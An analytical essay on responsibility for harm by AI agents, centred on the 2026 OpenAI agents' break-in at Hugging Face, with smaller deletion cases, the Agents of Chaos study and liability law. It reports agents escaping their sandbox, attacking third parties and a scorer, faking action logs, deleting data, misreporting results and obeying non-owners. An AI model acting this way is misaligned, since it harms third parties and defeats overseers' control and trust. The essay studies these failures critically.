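Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame excessive permissions, although that explanation may still be correct. Excessive permissions would explain why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did so when a careful engineer with the same permissions might not have. Amazon also built the tool, deployed it and employed the engineers, so the responsibility stays within one company whether the fault is attributed to the permissions or the agent.

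In a smaller case from July 2026, the agent made a plain mistake and reported it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website with Claude Opus 5, and had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content. The agent ran a comparison tool that needs a disposable database because it starts by emptying the one it is given, and the agent gave it the live database.

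The tool reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. A few minutes later the agent told the developer what had happened and said it was at fault. Most of the material survived in backups and other copies, but the developer had to rebuild the site. Antipov puts much of the responsibility on the set-up, which let an agent run dangerous commands on live data without isolation, limited roles or manual approval.

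### The television series

In October 2026 several news outlets, beginning with the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, reported that an AI agent had deleted an entire season of a television show. *Aftonbladet*'s sources said that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to the server holding the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, and that the agent had erased the edit beyond recovery. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027. On the first day of coverage, TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any involvement of AI (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

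TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent acting independently had caused the loss, and blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this didn't quite exclude AI, since a person could have made the error while using an AI tool. Lindqvist had said that most production companies now use AI. Priestley (2026) later removed most of that doubt in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reporting that an investigation by TV4 had found that human error was responsible and that no AI was involved.

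TV4 is not a neutral party, and none of these reports quotes Mastiff, which ran the server. But the account blaming an AI agent rests on unnamed sources, and none of the reports names the supposed agent's product or describes its task. On the present evidence, the loss should not count as damage by an agent. The edit was lost, but the raw footage survived, so the production team could cut the season again.

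The original version kept circulating after the denial. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation in the subheading, but its body retells the story as though an agent had deleted the season.

### *Agents of Chaos*

News reports depend on what the parties choose to disclose. *Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, provides a fuller record because the researchers set up the agents and kept the conversations. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging, stored memory and other tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions.

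Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change or withdraw its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Many of the researchers were non-owners, meaning they had no administrative authority over the agent they were talking to.

In the first case study, Natalie, who was not the owner of an agent called Ash, emailed it and asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that the secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting individual emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email set-up, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time.

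The reset removed Ash's access to its mail but left the secret in place. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but its owner, Chris, could still see the email on the provider's website. He had to reinstall the email software, which had taken a long time to set up. The researchers note that Ash could simply have suggested that Natalie change the password. They ask who is responsible when an agent's obligations to its owner conflict with its obligations to somebody else, and say they don't have an answer.

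This case makes it harder to say who the operator is, because Natalie set the goal and approved the drastic step, but Chris and his colleagues had granted the access that made it possible. Ash sought human approval before doing something destructive, as safety advice usually recommends, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority to give it.

Other agents took instructions from non-owners just as readily. They listed and transferred files, ran commands and searched the internet on behalf of people their owners had never mentioned, as long as the request didn't look harmful. A non-owner called Aditya told Ash that he urgently needed some emails, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. It then gave him the full text of nine.

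The agents sometimes distinguished owners from strangers, but not reliably. One became suspicious and refused when Aditya asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner, but it revealed the owner's private email address in the process. Another refused a direct request for a social security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it supplied the text with the number, bank details and medical information unredacted. The agents seem to have judged requests mainly by how suspicious they sounded, with little regard for who was making them.

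In *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers were trying to cause failures and had given the agents almost unlimited access. The agents were also less independent than the title suggests. Humans initiated most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work on their own. The paper also reports attempts that failed, including requests to forge an email and to tamper with data, which the agents refused.

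### What such cases cannot show

The public hears about agent failures when someone is angry enough to post about them or the story is strange enough to print. Speed also makes a good headline. The PocketOS incident took nine seconds, and *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that another developer lost about 48,000 files in 103 seconds in September 2026. The professor, William Baude of the University of Chicago, had asked Claude to renumber some pages. He lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then recovered them from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions. Because he got everything back, his case might never have made the news if he had been less prominent.

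Retelling also makes cases more dramatic. Six months after PocketOS recovered its data, Prada described the incident as an agent wiping out an entire company by deleting the code that ran it. The agent had deleted a database, and the company was still in business.

A collection of failures also can't show how often agents fail, because nobody has counted the runs in which an agent with similar access did its job and deleted nothing. Suppose ten serious deletions become public in a year. If agents had made 10,000 comparable runs, the rate would be one in a thousand; with ten million runs, it would be one in a million. An operator might reasonably accept the second risk, but probably not the first without a backup. Unreported failures would raise the true rate by an unknown amount. *Agents of Chaos* avoids this problem because it aims only to show that certain failures can happen, for which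 one example is enough, and does not estimate how often they do.

These reports also can't be used to tell whether agents are more dangerous than people with the same permissions, because they don't include how often each causes damage. Amazon may be right that an engineer could have caused its outage by hand, and TV4 says that a person destroyed its edit.

Several of the cases are also poor examples of specification gaming, where the harmful action does better on the stated goal than a harmless alternative. The hobbyist's agent fails this test because emptying the website's database did nothing to improve its pages. The damage to the 48,000 files seems to have been a mistake too. The developer had told the agent to change only a test copy, and Cross reports that the agent misread the boundary between folders because of a link in the file system. Ash's reset didn't even delete the email.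 PocketOS's agent appears to have guessed wrongly about staging and used a token for something other than its intended purpose.

These incidents are therefore better evidence about the dangers of broad access than about those of vague goals. They might be more informative about goals if the parties had published the instructions. Crane describes the agent's assignment only as a routine task, so outsiders cannot tell how much its wording left open.

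## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and chosen the task, so it was the developer, deployer and operator, while Hugging Face was a third party. The public record is fuller than for the PocketOS deletion because it includes what the agents wrote while they worked and what OpenAI's staff had noticed beforehand. OpenAI published its account on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, and outside investigators published theirs the same day.

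### The task and the access

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test that university researchers built from 898 real security flaws in popular software. It measures whether a model can turn a reported flaw into a working attack (Willison, 2026). An agent succeeds by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a target program. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs.

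The agents' goal was fairly precise. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The exact wording is not public. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had left the prompt out of its report, so outsiders cannot check whether the prompt mentioned other companies' systems.

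ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the target program cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. An agent given one of these tasks had no permitted way to succeed, like the mail-order agent whose supplier had switched off its server. The test gave no credit for reporting that a task was impossible.

The agents could run commands, and could install software from an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI meant them to have no internet access and no contact with agents on other tasks. It launched tens of thousands of them and gave some a large enough budget to run for days. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic review that its commercial products use. OpenAI already had software that scans agents' written reasoning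 for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests.

### What the agents did

The agents went far beyond the access OpenAI intended, reaching the internet, one another and eventually Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and most of the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

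According to the OpenAI technical report, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems, along with a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a testing application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later broke into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, nevertheless asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

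OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues give a somewhat different motive. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got the flag. Many therefore attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

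Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap. OpenAI also acknowledges that the agents were preoccupied with the scorer, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

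The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack did not raise their score.

This makes the incident hard to classify. Submitting a flag without solving the task would have been a clear case of specification gaming, because it would have earned full marks. The break-in earned nothing, so it was only an attempt at gaming, aimed at a scoring rule that OpenAI was not using. Checking the real scorer for loopholes would not have revealed the one the agents were trying to create.

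### Agents that went on and agents that declined

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then continued. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, then treated the message as authorisation. Ash, in *Agents of Chaos*, similarly mistook Natalie's approval for authorisation.

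Other agents declined. One called the activity on the message board "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, objecting that this would manipulate a real person. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One reasoned that it had no user to notify.

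These passages show that many agents could identify the act as unauthorised, so the harm did not result simply from a failure to recognise a boundary. They don't show that the models understood wrongdoing as a person would. OpenAI's staff learned nothing from the agents' reasoning at the time, because nobody was reading it.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. Its strongest figures concern the seemingly impossible tasks. Before the incident, its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than forty times as likely to be discussed as one that some OpenAI model had solved.

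Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. This is hard to separate from the difficulty of the tasks, because agents stop once they solve their task, so those that cannot solve it run longer and have more time to find the board. Both findings still point to the combination of an unreachable goal and a large budget for pursuing it.

The creators estimate that at least 30 percent of the 898 tasks, or about 270, are impossible as set. OpenAI's models had answered all but 198 at least once. If the estimate is right, models must have found correct flags for some 70 impossible tasks by a route the instructions ruled out, and a scorer that looked only at the flag would have passed them. The estimate may be too high, but a test that checks only the answer cannot show whether it is.

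Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, which offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Media reports suggest that OpenAI had been warned about its training approach, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

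After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this propensity can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the system prompt and harness from its commercial products. The system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and the harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its work step by step.

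The hundredfold drop comes from experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, and "can fall" may describe the best case. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the comparison doesn't show how much a clearer instruction alone would achieve. It had also restricted access to the research model that led the attack, so the figure may come from other models.

OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for recognising when a task is broken and either asking for clarification or stopping. It also now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in tool-using tests of its more capable models. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

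### What OpenAI's staff knew and decided

The agents acted without human direction, but people decided several times whether to let them continue. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's own reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | Nobody shut the work down |
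| June 27 | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found that they had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, blocked known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
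| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown party | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19–21 | An alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs, linked them to the break-in on July 20 and disclosed this the next day |
| July 23–29 | The research models were still in use elsewhere in the company | OpenAI shut them down, stopping the last known version on July 29 |

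OpenAI says that when it dealt with the July outage, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But others at the company had the information before it resumed the tests. One team had seen such activity in May, and the staff who handled the June alert had traced it to a message board. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its shorter post that they "should have".

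In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) interpret the same dates as a 64-day series of management failures. They reject the term "rogue" agents and prefer "AI model hazards", by which they mean ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable. OpenAI instead describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and emphasises that the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. Both descriptions can be accurate, because OpenAI did not know about the particular flaws, but some of its staff knew that agents had been getting past their restrictions.

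The critics' chronology makes one decision look worse than the evidence supports. Nguyen and colleagues mention the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in their entry for June 27, which suggests that staff saw activity on that scale and let it continue. Wijk and colleagues counted those messages in July, on a new board that agents created after OpenAI had wiped the old one. The 64-day period also ends when OpenAI stopped the last version of the research model, ten days after it began halting the ExploitGym runs.

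Critics have a stronger case about isolation and monitoring. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who argues that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" at OpenAI and that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. OpenAI's reports confirm that its monitoring did not cover these tests.

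Outside experts disagreed about whether the agents had done what OpenAI asked. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. The instructions that Wijk and colleagues later described support Hobbhahn's view, because they set a goal and also restricted the method.

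### The independent investigation

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which cover most of the agents that used the board.

The investigators found that some agents coordinated the work of hundreds of others, and some jeopardised their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain faked entries. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and there were only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive people.

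The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

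OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. Nearly all the evidence dates from July 7 to July 13. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was also out of scope.

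There is therefore good independent evidence about what the agents did, but little about the human decisions that matter most for responsibility. OpenAI is the only source for the sighting in May, the advice on June 27 and the reasons for resuming the tests. It disclosed all this without being legally required to. Booth reports that the incident-reporting laws in California and New York apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have since opened inquiries.

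### Disclosures by other laboratories

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six in which its models had compromised real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models had been given a fictional hacking exercise, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. In one run, Claude concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own, according to Anthropic's account, quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. A month before the Hugging Face attack, Google had reported that most of the incidents flagged by its agent monitoring involved agents misunderstanding instructions or pursuing a goal too aggressively, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind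 prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026).

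## The view that the developer should answer

People who hold the developer responsible usually begin with its control over training. An operator can word an instruction carefully and a deployer can restrict access, but neither decided which behaviour to reward in training. OpenAI rewarded an agent that had taken control of its machine to change the time on a practice post. Anyone who later gave that model a task would have inherited whatever it learned from the exercise.

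The developer also knows more about how an agent can fail, because it can run the same kind of task thousands of times before release. A company that uses the agent for one job may have no warning of a rare failure. When OpenAI reviewed a training run, it found that agents probed their restrictions more often as training went on, which no customer could have discovered.

A developer can also correct a bad tendency for every user at once. Suppose 100,000 companies use a coding agent for a total of ten million runs a year, and one run in a million ends in a deletion that costs $50,000. The deletions cost $500,000 a year, but the average company expects to lose only $5 a year, so it has little financial reason to spend even an hour on prevention. If the developer could stop the deletions by spending $400,000 a year on better training, the developer and the companies together would be $100,000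 a year better off. The developer has a much stronger reason to spend that money if it has to pay for the deletions.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the party that could prevent it at the lowest cost, which he called the cheapest cost avoider. This argument supports holding the developer responsible only while prevention costs less in training than elsewhere. If a company could avoid the worst deletions by spending five minutes setting up a password with narrower access, and only a few of the 100,000 companies needed to do so, the company might be able to prevent the harm at a lower cost than the developer.

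The last argument for this view is that the developer profits from the agent's work, while third parties get nothing from it and have no contract through which to demand better terms. A traveller who loses a car booking because a model deleted the rental firm's data did not choose the firm's software, let alone the model.

### "Rogue" agents and ordinary failures of management

Calling an agent "rogue" suggests that it escaped human control. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this language helps companies avoid responsibility. They develop their alternative, "AI model hazards", in a longer report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They argue that a model's outputs come from human decisions and processes, and reflect no independent intent or knowledge in the machine. At OpenAI, people set the agents' goals and deliberately loosened the rules for some of the work.

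Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise investigators to start with what managers decided and what they were responsible for. An investigator who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did may treat the incident as a scientific puzzle, and a company can more easily excuse an unsolved puzzle than an ignored alert. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. OpenAI's own later experiments give this view some support, since a model was much less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products.

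Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar complaint about the United Nations' scientific panel on AI in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. The panel's first brief treated the break-in mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not behave as its makers wanted. Tucker and colleagues object that this sidelines ordinary corporate liability and makes misconduct look like a technical mystery.

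OpenAI still describes the problem as misalignment. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

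These accounts conflict less than their authors suggest. A model can have a strong tendency to cheat, and its managers can also fail to monitor it. Nguyen and colleagues are right that "rogue" is a poor excuse, but they are too quick to steer investigators away from the model's behaviour. OpenAI's staff chose the training rewards, so asking why the model cheated can lead back to a management decision.

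Their argument also applies to companies that don't develop models. Most of the failures on their timeline concern how OpenAI ran and supervised a test. A bank that rented the same model, without having trained it, and ignored the same alerts would be open to the same criticism.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He still has to prove his allegations.

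California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. One prohibits unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental tests while it removed safeguards, broke its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. The other law concerns public nuisance, a condition that interferes with the safety, health or property of many people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

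He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He adds that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. According to the complaint, the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is a poor measure of how much damage the agents did. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give him detailed information about all the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how many affected anyone outside the company.

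According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its published chronology, OpenAI instead credits its own alert on July 19. In both accounts, OpenAI took about a week to recognise its own agents' work.

Boone reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also wants civil penalties and abatement, an order to end the nuisance. The complaint's title does not mention damages, and the suit is not designed to compensate Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents attacked. It would establish what OpenAI owes the public, which is separate from what it owes Hugging Face.

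Pusateri replied that the suit seems to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is partly true, since Anthropic's models had also compromised real systems during tests. But a common failing is not a complete defence in American negligence law. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs had none. The court reasoned that an entire industry can be careless. Pusateri's reply also makes it harder to call the danger a surprise, because OpenAI could have prepared for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

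Other states had acted earlier. In a letter of August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts told OpenAI that it had been "on notice of the risks". They cited press reports that an agent had left notes on escaping OpenAI's constraints, that earlier tests had found monitoring systems disconnected, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous evaluations. The letter is weaker evidence than OpenAI's later admissions because it relied on anonymous accounts.

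Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the attack. That case concerns ChatGPT rather than agents, but it includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Product liability and the search for a safer design

The White House would rather leave AI safety to lawsuits than write new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts warn US law may not cover rogue agents. Product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, is one possible way to fill that gap.

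A customer suing the model's developer over the mail-order company's deleted orders would first have to show that the model is a product. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The customer would then have to show a defect. For a design defect, many American courts ask whether the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it.

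Here the alternative might be a model trained to inspect records before deleting them. The customer would need evidence that such training was feasible, that it would not have made the agent much less useful, and that it would probably have saved the orders. A rival model that inspects records first would be good evidence of all three. If every available model sometimes deletes records without inspecting them, the customer's case is much harder to prove, even though the danger is just as great.

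The last obstacle is that American product liability law generally covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but not purely financial losses. A court might not treat a missing order as property damage.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would remove the first obstacle by classifying AI systems as products. In a statement published by his office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue if it injures their child. The bill is less strict than the comparison suggests, because it uses the language of negligence. It makes developers liable when a "failure to exercise reasonable care" causes harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

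Hawley called for product-liability standards again after the Hugging Face attack (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. Evidence of a safer alternative design would help to prove a defect, but the Directive doesn't require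 it.

A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the damage, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so an AI company does not escape liability just because another firm built its model into a coding tool. A manufacturer may have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict that defence.

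The Directive still would not have helped PocketOS, even if the timing and location had been right, because it compensates only natural persons and covers destroyed data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. A European hobbyist whose personal website an agent wiped might have a claim, but a professor who lost a year of lecture notes probably would not.

Product liability also fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because OpenAI hadn't sold anyone a defective product. Most of the agents ran on an unfinished research model that was never meant for release, and OpenAI was using it on its own computers.

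### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity

Another rule in American law applies even without a sale. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage from flying debris, however careful it was, because some danger remains after every reasonable precaution. Lawyers call such activities abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School proposes adding advanced AI to this category.

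AI companies say that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that the safeguards on them are bound to be imperfect. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, concludes that some risk to digital infrastructure remains however careful the companies are. If a court accepted this argument, a victim would have to prove that the AI activity caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Judges and juries would no longer need to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care requires.

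The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, sets two conditions for this kind of liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. More than a billion people use AI, but very few organisations train or test the most capable models, so a claimant would more easily meet the second condition by defining the activity as training or testing them.

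The requirement of physical harm is a more serious obstacle. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, whereas AI agents have mostly stolen or destroyed data. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack causes physical damage, and that state legislatures could also extend it. His version would not apply only to developers, since it might make the company hosting a model and the person using it each liable for the full loss.

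Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gave the fullest argument for this approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under negligence, a court asks whether the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution. But nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe, so a developer could take every recognised precaution and still expose the public to a large risk without being liable for the resulting harm. Negligence therefore gives it little financial reason to invent better precautions, or to hold back a model when the existing ones aren't good enough, whereas strict liability gives it a reason to do both.

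Some disasters would cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit could not deter companies from risking them. Weil proposes adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse. Suppose a practice carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a minor accident with the same cause. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 million. To charge the developer that amount through minor accidents alone, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages for each one.

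No court could confidently estimate a one-in-a-million chance like the one in the example, and a tenfold error would change the penalty tenfold. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants, and the Constitution limits how far such damages can exceed the actual harm. Weil recognises that his proposal requires a change in the doctrine. His argument for ordinary strict liability is much easier to accept, because it doesn't depend on estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

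Porcaro and Weil's case for strict liability is strongest if accidents will happen even at careful companies. Nguyen and colleagues, however, think this accident happened because OpenAI was not careful. If they are right, ordinary negligence law could deal with it. Pusateri's reply to California creates a related difficulty for OpenAI. If every major laboratory faces the problem despite its precautions, that helps OpenAI resist a charge of unusual carelessness, but it also supports treating the activity as abnormally dangerous.

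### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy responded to the attack with a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, October 1, 2026). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which was written for human offenders and generally requires intent. At a Senate hearing the day before that report, the law professor Paul Ohm said that existing law makes it hard to hold anybody responsible for what an agent does, particularly when no human intended a computer crime.

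葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (roughly, "US senators push AI agent liability bill to prevent malicious automated attacks"), explains that the bill sets different standards for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowing recklessness about the hacking damage its agent might cause. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

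A developer could therefore be liable for a danger it should have noticed, while an operator would be liable only if it knew of the danger. This matches the view that developers know more. It differs from strict liability because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, even if its agent broke into a hospital.

If the bill had been law in July, prosecutors could easily have shown that OpenAI knew its agents could hack, since it was running the test to measure that ability. The dispute would have been about whether the safeguards were reasonable. The bill probably wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because its agent deleted data with a working token from the company's own files, and that doesn't look much like hacking.

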